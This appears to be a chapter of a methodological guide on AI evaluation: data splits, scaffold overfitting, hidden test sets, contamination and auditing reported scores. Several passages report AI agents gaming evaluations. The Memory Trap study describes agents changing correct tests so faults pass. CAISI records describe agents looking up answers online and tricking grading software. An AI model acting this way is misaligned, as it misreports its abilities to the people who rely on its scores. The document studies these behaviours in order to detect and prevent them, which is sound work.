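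Suppose the frozen prompt scored 63.2% on the validation questions but got only 55 of the 100 test questions right. The evaluator reports 55%, with an interval from about 45% to 65%. The drop isn't strong evidence of overfitting, since a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 15% of the time if the prompt were equally good on both sets.

The evaluator can read the 45 failures, and METR asks evaluators to describe why the agent failed in each test run that fell short of the best score. But once someone uses those failures to change the prompt, the 100 questions become part of the validation split, which now has 380. The 55% is still the test score for the original prompt, but the new prompt has no test score until it is tested on new questions.

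The new questions should come from the same source and go through the same checks as the old ones. They may still be slightly harder or easier, as new images were in the ImageNet study. The evaluator can therefore run both the old and the new prompt on the new questions, and state in the plan that both scores will be reported. If the old prompt gets 52% and the new one gets 60%, those scores can be compared even if the new questions differ in difficulty from the old ones, because both prompts were run on the same questions.

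An evaluator who expects to need a second test can reserve some questions for it at the start. Dividing the 100 test questions into two groups of 50 would allow two clean tests, but the margin of error on each would be ±13.6 points. If no questions were reserved and nobody can write new ones, the evaluator can still publish the improved prompt's score as a validation score, next to the original test score.

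A test split stays useful for longer if nobody tunes on it. An evaluator can run the same frozen configuration on ten models and publish all ten scores, because none of the scores influenced the prompt. It is harder to guarantee that the prompt is unaffected by test results when the same people read one model's failures and then write the prompt for the next.

### Tests whose questions the developer never sees

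Outside organisations can enforce the one-run rule by keeping the questions private. NIST (2026) launched its AITE programme on 24 July. Data providers contribute an original dataset and a task that nobody else can access, and model providers voluntarily submit models for testing on it. NIST runs the tests and publishes scores with measures of uncertainty.

The programme is still very small, and most subjects don't have a test yet. At launch it had three tests and results from one model. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually, but will accept only a very limited number in the first phase. It tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows, so a developer may have to wait.

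*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes three sets of puzzles for ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Anyone can train on the 400 public puzzles. Another 120 are semi-private, because ARC Prize has to send them to AI companies' servers to test their models. The last 120 are private, and in theory nothing about them has leaked. ARC Prize reports the best scores only on the semi-private and private sets.

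In the 2025 ARC Prize contest, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries. Under the contest rules, the live leaderboard scored entries on the semi-private set, and the organizers reported the final results once, on the private set, after submissions closed. Teams could use the leaderboard to choose between their entries without learning anything about their private scores, so the leaderboard served as a validation split and the private set as a test split. The winning team solved 24% of the 120 private puzzles, with a margin of error of roughly ±7.6 points.

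ARC Prize's testing policy is meant to limit exposure of the semi-private set. AI companies must agree not to retain the puzzles, and ARC Prize tells them not to expect repeated rounds of testing to help them improve a model. ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and semi-private sets. Public puzzles are easier to overfit, so if the gap between the scores narrows over time, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked. ARC Prize doesn't expect any set to stay fresh indefinitely and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

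Keeping questions hidden costs money and limits who can take part. Someone has to keep writing new puzzles, and ARC Prize caps each semi-private run at $10,000, so a system that costs more to run can't get a verified score. To test an open model on its private tasks, METR has to find a company that runs the model correctly and keeps no data.

Hidden questions also make elicitation harder. If a model loses ten points because of its answer format, a developer who can't see the failures won't know that. Public examples in the same format as the hidden questions reduce this risk, because the developer can find such faults before submitting the model.

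## Splitting tasks for AI agents

An AI agent is a language model in a scaffold that lets it act over many steps, for instance by running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. Evaluators test agents on tasks instead of questions. In a typical task, the agent has to fix a bug in a program, and the marking software then runs the program to check the fix.

Agents need the same three splits, but tasks are scarcer and more expensive than questions. Running an agent with a spending limit of $4 per task once on SWE-bench, a benchmark of over 2,000 programming tasks from GitHub, could cost more than $8,000 (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024, *AI Agents That Matter*). Most agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a popular set of command-line tasks, has 89.

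The evaluator also tunes the scaffold as well as the prompt, and the scaffold's code can store a great deal about particular tasks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a lookup table could score 100% on many agent benchmarks. They consider overfitting much more serious here than contamination, because a developer can program knowledge of the test directly into the agent.

### Why a whole family belongs in one split

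Tasks that share a code repository, a website or a template form a family. The evaluator should put all the tasks in a family in the same split, as with questions about the same passage.

Suppose a benchmark has 30 tasks in six families, each consisting of five bugs in one repository. During tuning, the evaluator sees the agent struggling to run one repository's tests and adds the right command to the scaffold. This helps with the other four bugs in that repository but not with bugs in other repositories. After many such changes, the agent fixes 80% of bugs in the repositories used for tuning and 60% in new ones.

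If the evaluator picks 15 of the 30 tasks at random for testing, each test task has a 96% chance of sharing its repository with a tuning task, and the expected score is about 79%. If the evaluator instead uses one repository for training, two for validation and three for testing, the expected score is 60%, which matches the expected score on a new repository.

The drawback of splitting by family is a very wide interval. An agent that can't get a program to run will fail all five of that program's tasks, so results within a family tend to agree. The table is based on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between tasks in the same family, with the same correction as for questions that share a passage.

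| Test split | Margin at 60% if tasks were unrelated | Margin with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 families of 5 tasks | ±24.8 points | ±42.9 points |
| 3 families of 20 tasks | ±12.4 points | ±40.2 points |
| 6 families of 5 tasks | ±17.5 points | ±30.4 points |
| 15 families of 1 task | ±24.8 points | ±24.8 points |

Adding 45 more bugs from the same three repositories hardly narrows the interval, while taking 15 bugs from 15 repositories narrows it a lot. Even ±42.9 points is too narrow, because it assumes that the evaluator knows the correlation. An evaluator who has to estimate the correlation from three family scores should replace the 1.96 in the formula with 4.30, which makes the interval wide enough to include almost every possible score.

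If software tunes the scaffold automatically, an evaluator with only six families can use nested cross-validation, with each family as an outer fold. This uses all 30 tasks for testing and brings the margin of error to roughly ±30 points. A comparison between two scaffolds can be more precise than either score, because both are tested on the same hard repositories.

Tasks can also interfere with each other during a test. WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites, includes a copy of Reddit that limits how often an agent can post. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents were much more likely to fail the posting tasks when they did them one after another.

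### How METR measured its own elicitation

By early 2024, METR had spent about a year improving its scaffolds and wanted to measure how much this had helped. It collected new tasks for this measurement "to avoid possible overfitting to tasks which informed our scaffolding iteration".

The new set had 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, server repairs and estimation questions. METR (2024) left out any task it had used in developing or training its agents. It then ran the same version of GPT-4 in several scaffolds. The simplest could only run commands and Python code. The most elaborate had more tools and proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model trained on human ratings chose the best one.

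The simplest scaffold completed 30% of the tasks and the most elaborate 38%, each with a margin of ±6 points. METR didn't consider the difference statistically significant. By comparison, OpenAI's training of GPT-4 to follow instructions had raised the simplest agent's score from 5% to 30%. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to improve an agent dramatically once the developer has trained the model well, although it expected better techniques would still add something.

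METR calculated the margins by resampling tasks, not families. Three question-answering families carry 55% of the weight, so the uncertainty would probably be larger than ±6 points for a different mix of families. METR also included some families only after seeing another GPT-4 agent succeed at at least one of their tasks, and it warns that this may exaggerate differences between agents.

METR suggests that other evaluators tune agents on the public part of its task suite and test them on the private part. It also expects evaluators to write extra training tasks, so they can improve an agent without overfitting to the tasks they use for comparisons.

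### Matching the held-out tasks to the claim

A new bug in a familiar repository can fairly test some claims about an agent but not others. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the more general the claim, the more the test tasks should differ from the tuning tasks. They examined 17 agent benchmarks and counted how many held out test data suited to how general their claims were.

| Claim about the agent | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did |
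|---|---|---|
| It does one kind of task under fixed conditions | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| It does one kind of task even when conditions change | Examples from changed conditions | 3 of 6 |
| It does any task in one domain, such as web browsing | Whole kinds of task | 1 of 8 |
| It works in any domain | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

The count overstates how many benchmarks had a suitable holdout, because it includes those whose designers had only said they planned to add one. Seven of the 17 had no holdout and no stated plan to add one.

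In 2024, the top agent on the WebArena benchmark was STeP, which scored 35.8%, over ten points more than the next best. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks. To open a Reddit user's profile, for example, STeP added a set ending to the web address, which works only until the site changes its addresses. If each procedure has a 2% chance of having stopped working and a task needs 30 of them, the agent fails 45% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues think benchmark designers should make such shortcuts impossible, since that is easier than checking every agent. They don't blame STeP's developers, whose aim was to handle a known list of tasks.

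In 2026, researchers who use a benchmark often still have to build the holdout themselves, and their choices cover all four rows of the table:

- Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, split SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, so that every split has the same mix of repositories. This tests new bugs in familiar code.
- MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from a benchmark called DeepSWE. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, scores drop sharply on the changed versions, although some of these may simply be harder.
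- For ALFWorld, a simulated household that agents explore through text, Ding and colleagues tuned on three kinds of chore and tested on those and three others.
- *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tunes one scaffold on five benchmarks from different domains. It then tests the scaffold on held-out tasks from those five and on five other benchmarks that played no part in the first stage of tuning.

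How far a gain generalizes can depend heavily on this choice. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a program improved a scaffold using three tasks about making computer systems run better. The average score rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same type, with no clear gain on unrelated types.

### When a program tunes the scaffold

Programs can now rewrite a scaffold's code much as a prompt optimiser rewrites a prompt. A typical run in Lee, Nair and colleagues' *Meta-Harness* (2026) tests about 60 scaffolds.

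In one encouraging result, Lee and colleagues used 250 olympiad maths problems to tune a scaffold that searches a large collection for useful solved examples. On 200 new problems, the scaffold raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which had not been used in the tuning.

For Terminal-Bench 2, however, they tuned and reported on the same 89 tasks, so the result is a validation score by the definitions used here. They explain that the benchmark is small and expensive, that a split would have weakened the tuning, and that other developers do the same. They also searched the code for text copied from particular tasks. Their scaffold scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for one built by hand, a difference of about one and a half tasks.

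In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 training, 10 validation and 34 test tasks. The table shows their results with a different optimiser, next to their results from tuning and scoring on all 89 tasks.

| Model | Same 89 tasks, before and after | 34 held-out tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9% → 73.0% | 63.3% → 64.5% |
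| GPT-5.4 | 75.9% → 78.6% | 72.1% → 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.9% → 57.4% | 54.4% → 53.0% |
| Average | 67.6% → 69.7% | 63.2% → 63.2% |

The researchers see this as a sign of severe overfitting, but a safer conclusion is that the optimiser hardly improved the scaffold. The average gain was only 2.1 points even on the tasks used for tuning, and some of that probably came from picking the best of five scaffolds. Each of the 34 test tasks counts for almost three points, so a real gain of two points would also be easy to miss. Making five attempts with the original scaffold and keeping any that passed the tests solved 82.0% of the tasks, so extra attempts helped far more than tuning.

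Ding and colleagues found larger gains and traced where they came from. They compared the optimised scaffold with the original given the same amount of computing, and with a version of the optimised scaffold that had its shortcuts disabled. In one case, the optimiser raised a small model's score on 48 SWE-bench tasks by 27.1 points, or 13 tasks. Extra computing alone accounted for three of these. Another three depended on a warning against long edits, with limits based on the tuning tasks. The remaining seven came from changes that might help anywhere, such as telling the model when an edit hadn't changed any file.

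They repeated this for 25 combinations of model, benchmark and optimiser. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain on the tuning tasks, shortcuts explained an average of at least 54% of the gain and extra computing explained 14%. Excluding ALFWorld, the gain was smaller on held-out tasks than on tuning tasks in 13 of 15 cases, and in four cases the optimised scaffold did worse than the original.

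Choosing the scaffold by its validation score helped in 10 of 16 cases and hurt in six. Ding and colleagues conclude that validation doesn't reliably prevent overfitting, partly because held-out gains fell short of tuning gains in 14 cases. But no validation split could eliminate that gap, because the best tuning score is inflated. Validation can only help choose the best of the available scaffolds, and with 24 tasks, as in their SWE-bench split, the choice will sometimes be wrong.

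Tuning a scaffold may also make an agent more reliable without widening the range of tasks it can do. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) found that optimised scaffolds mostly helped agents succeed more often on tasks they could already solve, while the share of tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly. An evaluator who allows many attempts in a test for dangerous abilities should therefore try the original scaffold too.

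### Shortcuts that work on the test tasks too

A held-out score can still mislead if the tuning and test tasks share a flaw. Many questions in LiveMath, a multiple-choice benchmark of advanced mathematics, include an option saying that another option is right but a stronger result can be proved. Whenever this option appears, it is the correct answer. It appears in 21 of the 35 tuning questions and 53 of the 124 test questions in Ding and colleagues' split. All three optimisers they tested found the pattern.

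With one of these scaffolds, a very small model answered all 53 of those test questions correctly, but only 22 (31%) of the other 71, where it had to do some mathematics. Its overall test score was therefore 60%. No test question had leaked, and the evaluator had kept the splits separate.

On ALFWorld, the optimiser expanded one scaffold from 66 lines of code to 503, including a list of where 47 kinds of object are usually found. This scaffold completed every tuning task and 93.3% of the held-out ones without calling the language model under test. The held-out tasks included kinds of chore that were not in the tuning tasks, but the optimiser was itself a strong model, and Ding and colleagues suspect that it had already learned about the benchmark in training.

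One way to find such shortcuts is to change how the benchmark presents its tasks without changing the tasks themselves. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) have one model improve the scaffold while another looks for presentation changes that reduce the gain. They use separate tasks for tuning the scaffold, finding these changes and confirming their effect, and reserve another set for a single final test. On 21 difficult programming tasks, the gain from an existing optimiser's scaffold fell from 8.6 points to 3.8 when the researchers reformatted the task descriptions and the tools' output. The gain from their own method fell only from 11.4 points to 10.5. The existing optimiser's drop equals one task out of 21, so this is weak evidence that their method is better, but evaluators can use the same check on any scaffold.

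### Memory carried from one task to the next

Many agents keep notes between sessions. If an agent fixes a bug in one test task and writes down how, it may find the solution to the next task in its own notes. The same happens if it attempts one task five times and can read its earlier attempts. The score then depends on the order of the tasks and no longer measures how an agent without those notes would do.

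Notes can also distort a result without containing any solution. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents first did small maintenance jobs in which the program was correct but its test was out of date, so changing the test was the right repair. Many wrote this down as a general procedure. The researchers then gave the agents 50 cases where the test was right and the program was wrong, and found that memory could lead them to cheat by changing the test so it no longer caught the fault.

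The usual remedy is to start every attempt in a fresh environment with an empty memory. Wang, Zhu and colleagues, for example, created a new remote sandbox (an isolated computer) for each attempt. If the agent will have a memory when people use it, the evaluator can let it take notes on the tuning tasks, then freeze those notes and start every test task with the same copy.

An evaluator can check that nothing carries over between tasks by planting a random string in one task and searching for it in the records of later ones. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) instead uses such strings to test whether programming agents remember what they should. The software generates each string during the test, so an agent can only know it from an earlier session. The paper warns that generating strings this way offers no protection if someone accidentally leaves the reference solutions where the agent can read them.

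Learning within a single task is not a leak. Wang, Zhu and colleagues let agents revise their own notes and tools while playing each of the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 this way, compared with 43.3 with a fixed scaffold. The score fairly measures how well an agent learns an unfamiliar game, as long as the agent starts each game without notes from the others.

### Looking up the answers

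An agent with internet access may find the solution to a test task online. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, used an AI tool to search its past test records for cheating. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports the share of records in which an agent succeeded by cheating.

On Cybench, a set of security challenges, agents found answers or walkthroughs online in 0.3% of the records. On SWE-bench Verified, they looked up newer versions of the code in 0.1% of the records. Hamin and Edelman call both of these solution contamination. They treat tricking the grading software as a separate problem, which they found in 0.2% of the SWE-bench Verified records and 4.8% of those from an internal security benchmark.

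All these figures are lower bounds, and they are shares of all attempts, including failures. If an agent solves 20% of its tasks, cheating in 0.3% of attempts accounts for 1.5% of its successes. That is still too little to change most conclusions.

Looking up answers can be much more common when a benchmark has been online for years. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested web-searching agents on medical exam questions. Alibaba's Tongyi agent came across the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions on the MedMCQA benchmark, but less than 3% on MedQA. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 MedQA questions in a sample of 100. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a low rate for one agent or benchmark applies to another.

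Cutting off the internet stops an agent from finding leaked answers but may also remove much of the ability the evaluator wants to measure. On MedMCQA, the Tongyi agent scored 72.5% without web search and 87.3% with it. In the largest group of questions with leaked answers, it got about 97.5% right. If that rate holds for all the leaked questions, it got about 84% of the others right, so the leaks added about three points of the 15-point gain. Most of the gain seems to have come from legitimate searching, unless the questions with leaked answers were much harder than the rest.

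A programming agent rarely needs the open web, so the evaluator can give it local copies of the required packages, dated before the fix, and remove later versions of the code. If an agent has to search, the evaluator can block sites known to host the benchmark and save every query and page for checking. Hamin and Edelman also recommend stating in the prompt what the agent may not do, and agreeing on shared rules for everyone who uses a benchmark.

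Evaluators still need to read the records, because blocking known sites misses forums and copied exam papers. Software can help but misses some leaks. On one medical benchmark, Wang, Zhang and colleagues' detector found 83% of the leaked answers that people had identified. Private or newly written tasks avoid the problem because their solutions aren't online.

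## Checking a reported score

Most people who rely on a capability score didn't produce it. They find it in a paper, on a sales page or in a system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model), and have to judge whether it predicts how the model will do on new questions. To do that, they need some facts about how the evaluator got the score, and they may then want to run their own checks.

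### What a report has to state

The table shows what the evaluator in the running example would disclose, using the tuning log and the disappointing test result from earlier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source of the few-shot examples | None in the final prompt; five from the training split tried and dropped |
| Questions used for tuning | The 280 validation questions |
| Configurations tried | Six, in seven runs |
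| Runs on the test split | One |
| Validation score | 177 of 280 (63.2%) |
| Test score | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| 95% interval for the test score | 45% to 65% |
| Exclusions and reruns | None |

The number of configurations includes the ones the evaluator rejected, because they could also have scored well by chance. If a report doesn't give this number, the reader shouldn't assume that only one was tried. Counts are more useful than percentages alone because they let the reader check the arithmetic. For instance, a single attempt at 100 questions can't produce a score of 78.4%, so either some questions are missing or the evaluator averaged several attempts.

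Anyone who wants to repeat a test needs to know exactly how it was run. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and every setting that affects the answers. Evaluators should also say whether the model's safeguards were on, because a model that refuses to answer questions about dangerous chemistry will get a low score on them even if it could answer them correctly.

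### Plans and logs

A dated plan lets readers compare what the evaluators planned with what the report describes. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase protocol for this: setting goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting data, analysing it and drawing conclusions. At the end of the third phase, the evaluators submit their plan to a repository that records the date. The plan can be public or open only to selected reviewers. At the end of the sixth phase, they add a final report that explains every departure from the plan.

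Departures from the plan are acceptable if the evaluators explain them. The plan can also list which tests a team will use to check progress during development and which it will save for the finished model, so readers know which scores are validation scores.

A date stamp on a plan doesn't prove that nobody had already run the test. Carro and colleagues argue that feedback on the plan discourages people from running the test first, because reviewers may ask for changes that a finished study can't make. They also say that their protocol takes extra work and doesn't suit rushed, exploratory or routine evaluations. Their six worked cases are five existing studies and a hypothetical one, so they show how to fill in the protocol but not whether it prevents inflated scores.

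Logs record what happened after the plan was made. If they label each run with its purpose, as the International Network recommends, an auditor can count the final test runs and compare the total with the report. Numbering all runs in sequence also makes a missing run easier to notice.

Even careful teams can have gaps in their records. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) released 42 files of results with *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for software that detects made-up citations. They disclose that only three of the files record when the run took place and a fingerprint of the questions it used. None records the software version. For the other 39 files, an auditor can't confirm that the scores belong to the current questions.

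### Searching the prompt

The quickest check is to search the prompt for text from the test questions, which takes a few minutes. The auditor needs the complete prompts that the model received, because a template doesn't show which few-shot examples the software inserted. Mitra and Mahmud's method, which searches for runs of eight words that appear in both the prompt and the test questions, is a reasonable start.

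A whole test question followed by its answer is a clear sign of leakage. So is an unusual combination of details, such as the same name, price and quantity. A shorter match may just be a stock phrase, or come from a reference document that users will have too.

The search misses paraphrases and hints, so someone should also read the instructions. If the company keeps its prompt secret, an outsider can ask it to run the search and publish the matches.

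### Comparing validation and test scores

This check is easy if the report gives both the validation and test scores. With 280 validation questions, 100 test questions and an accuracy of about 60%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to 11 points in either direction. Tuning usually makes the validation score a little higher.

If the validation score is more than 11 points above the test score, the prompt may have overfitted to the validation set. This is a problem with the tuning, but the test score is still sound if the evaluator ran the test only once. A test score far above the validation score, such as 78% against 63%, is more suspicious because test answers may have leaked into the prompt.

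The two splits may also differ in difficulty. Kim and colleagues gave twelve language models the same prompt and measured how often each wrongly called a genuine citation fake. GPT-5.1's error rate rose from 41.1% on the development split to 48.1% on the test split, while GPT-5.4's hardly changed. The researchers say that the genuine citations in the test split are harder and that the differences between splits are within the range expected from chance.

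When 180 of DeepSeek-R1's 831 test requests failed, the researchers calculated its error rate from the remaining answers, and the rate seemed to improve from 62.3% to 31.9%. An auditor should therefore check how many answers are missing before looking for another explanation.

To find out whether the test split is harder, the evaluator can run the original, untuned prompt on both splits. If the original and tuned prompts both score eight points lower on the test split, its questions are probably harder. If only the tuned prompt does, overfitting is more likely.

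### Rerunning with fresh training examples

If the few-shot examples look suspicious, the auditor can replace them with others from the training split and run the test again. Each new set of examples requires another pass through the test questions.

The total score may not be enough to detect leaked answers. Suppose the prompt contains the answers to eight of 100 test questions, and the model answers 60% of unseen questions correctly. Replacing those examples lowers the expected score by only 3.2 points, and switching to less helpful examples could easily lower it as much. The auditor should score the eight questions separately. If the model got all eight right before the change and only five afterwards, while its results on the other 92 hardly changed, the old examples were probably giving away answers.

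A drop across all the questions is more likely to have an innocent cause, such as new examples that use a different answer format or whose answers are mostly the same letter. Trying several sets of examples helps rule out these causes.

The model may also have changed. When Kim and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026, it wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine citations on the development split. In September it wrongly flagged 15.4%, an increase they attribute to changes in the hosted service. An auditor should therefore rerun the original prompt alongside the new prompts and compare only results from the same day.

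### Rerunning on new questions

Testing the model on newly written questions is the most expensive check, but it can catch contamination as well as leaks in the prompt. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Scale AI built to find out whether models had overfitted GSM8K, the collection of school maths problems. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, describe how they made the new problems as similar as possible to the old ones:

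1. They showed human writers three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and asked for a new problem with the same number. Nobody used a language model to write the problems.
2. Other people reviewed each problem and solved it without seeing the answer. If their answer differed from the writer's, the researchers discarded the problem.
3. From the problems that passed, they selected a set whose answers were about as large as GSM8K's. This left 1,205 of the original 2,108.

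They also tested how well the two sets matched. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets, which suggests the sets are similarly difficult, since those models couldn't have seen the old problems.

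The researchers then tested newer models on both sets, using five few-shot examples from GSM8K's training split. The worst models scored about eight points lower on the new problems. With this many problems, chance could explain a gap of three or four points, but not one of eight. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, which is stronger evidence than one bad result. Leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Changing the number and source of the few-shot examples affected the scores but not the overall pattern.

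Even the overfitted models could do some maths. Phi-2's GSM8K score was too high, as it scored six points lower on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them.

Memorisation explained only part of the gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger gaps, but the relationship was modest. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K problems, yet the models showed almost no overfitting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems, or introduced selection bias by using benchmark scores to choose which version of a model to release.

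Later papers are also cautious. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that the gap could also come from imperfect matching, or from models that had learned GSM8K's style. It proposes training a simple program to tell the old and new problems apart. If the program does no better than guessing, the matching probably worked. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accepts GSM1k as evidence that some models had seen GSM8K, but says GSM1k doesn't separate contamination from every other cause.

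Models can also be trained on new questions once they are published. Scale AI promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025 at the latest, so a model trained since then may have had those problems in its training data too.

### What newer studies found

The reassuring result for leading models in 2024 doesn't hold for every strong model in 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun of MaxxBench, the set of 89 altered programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than any in the GSM1k study, but the altered tasks may also be harder.

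The researchers also looked for more direct evidence that a model had seen the tests. In a set of command-line tasks, they checked whether the model mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden marking code. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on nine of 63 tasks, and the earlier Kimi K3 on one. In one task, the model had to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. When the researchers asked it to list its instructions, it gave the exact range of notes that the hidden tests allowed for each of the four voices, although the instructions gave no ranges. Music textbooks list typical ranges, so the model could have guessed these. The difference between the two models is harder to explain by guessing, although another language model counted the cases and may have made mistakes.

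Other studies hide part of a multiple-choice question, such as one of the options, and ask the model to fill it in. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed the missing part much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. This suggests the models remember some of the older questions, but doesn't show how much that raises their scores. The researchers also suspect that patterns in some questions make the missing option easier to guess.

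Estimates of contamination depend heavily on the method. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) examined 513 MMLU questions. Text matching flagged 13.8% of them as contaminated, while hiding words and options produced signs of memorisation on 72.5%. Reddy and Karmakar estimate that contamination added three to five points to accuracy, depending on the subject area. An auditor who reads that a benchmark is "14% contaminated" should ask how the researchers measured contamination, and shouldn't subtract 14 points from the score.

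### What papers and system cards disclose

*HALLMARK* is a good example of disclosure because it gives development and test scores side by side for nearly every tool. Kim and colleagues state that their main table uses the development split. They developed one of the tools alongside the benchmark, so they leave it out of the ranking and treat its score as an upper limit. They also made sure that no fabricated citation in one public split was based on a genuine citation in the other. They admit that their hidden split doesn't meet this standard, since 109 of its 244 fabricated citations are altered versions of genuine ones in the public data.

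In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) fine-tuned a small model to cancel planned actions when it lost the evidence or permission for them. The fine-tuned versions made the right decision 77–92% of the time, compared with 45–63% for models without this training. Some of the test scenarios came from generators that Abouzahra had kept out of training. But Abouzahra acknowledges that they aren't "a previously untouched final test", because earlier evaluations had taken place while the training material was still being developed.

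The paper also warns against overestimating the amount of data. Its 14,700 scored records come from running seven models on 350 scenarios with three prompts and scoring every reply under two sets of rules. A confidence interval that treated all 14,700 as independent would be far too narrow. Given these warnings, fine-tuning probably helped in these scenarios, but 77–92% isn't a sound forecast for unfamiliar ones.

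*Think Fast* (2026) measures what models can do without written reasoning. When a model often wrote out its reasoning anyway, the researchers tried a second method that enforced the format of its replies. They disclose that the main results use whichever method worked better for each model and benchmark. A reader still needs to know whether they made that choice on the same questions that produced the score. If they did, choosing the better of two equally good methods on 100 questions would add two or three points on average.

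A held-out set doesn't help readers if nobody reports scores on it. *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of tasks based on Indian office work, has 321 public tasks and 181 private ones. The paper openly states that it reports no scores on the private tasks and doesn't describe how Navital Labs built them, so readers can judge its results only by the public tasks. It also warns that a difference of eight tasks between two models isn't meaningful with only one run per task.

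System cards seem to disclose less. Carro and colleagues looked at recent cards from some of the largest developers, including the late-2025 cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They found very little information about why the developers had chosen the benchmarks, whether they had run others without reporting them, or whether the test data overlapped with the training data. The usual reason for choosing a benchmark was its popularity.

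A developer who runs 20 benchmarks and publishes the best eight is selecting results, even if every score is correct. Carro and colleagues don't discuss whether the cards identify the questions used to tune prompts, so their criticism isn't evidence that developers tune on test questions. Their criticism also doesn't cover cards from 2026, which may say more. If a card doesn't say which questions the developer used for tuning, the reader can't tell whether its scores are validation or test scores.

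### Auditing a claim of 78%

Suppose a company advertises that its model scores 78% on a test of 100 four-choice questions. When an auditor asks how it got this result, the company says its engineers wrote 40 prompts in advance, ran each one on all 100 questions and published the best score. Every prompt contained the same eight solved examples. The auditor finds that all eight came from the test, and the saved answers show that the model got all eight right.

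The usual formula gives an interval from 70% to 86%, but it doesn't account for either problem. The auditor first removes the eight leaked questions. The model got 70 of the other 92 right, or 76%.

The 76% is still the best of 40 results. The amount to subtract from it depends on how closely the prompts' results are correlated, which the auditor can calculate if the company kept all 40 sets of answers. The table assumes that the prompts are equally good.

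| Correlation between prompts | Average inflation on 92 questions | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7 points | 65% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 points | 69% |
| 0.8 | 4.5 points | 72% |

If some prompts really were better than others, the inflation would be somewhat smaller. Each estimate also has a margin of error of roughly five to eight points.

The auditor can also check whether the model from the running example, which answers 60% of unseen questions correctly, could have produced this result. The chance that its best score across 40 prompts would reach 70 out of 92 is at most about 4%, however correlated the prompts' scores are. The reported model's accuracy on unseen questions is therefore unlikely to be below 60%.

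All of this holds only if the engineers wrote the prompts in advance and didn't add hints after reading the model's mistakes on the test. The calculation also can't correct for contamination.

If the company's account is accurate, the auditor can conclude that the model does far better than the 25% expected from guessing, and that its accuracy is most likely in the 60s or low 70s. The result doesn't support the advertised 78%, or show that the model meets a customer's requirement of 75% or beats a rival with a clean score of 70%.

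If the benchmark has another 300 questions that nobody has used, the company can get a much better estimate by running the winning prompt on them once. It can keep the eight solved examples, because they don't reveal the answers to any of the new questions. The margin of error would be about ±5.4 points, and the run would take 300 answers, compared with the 4,000 the company used to choose the prompt.
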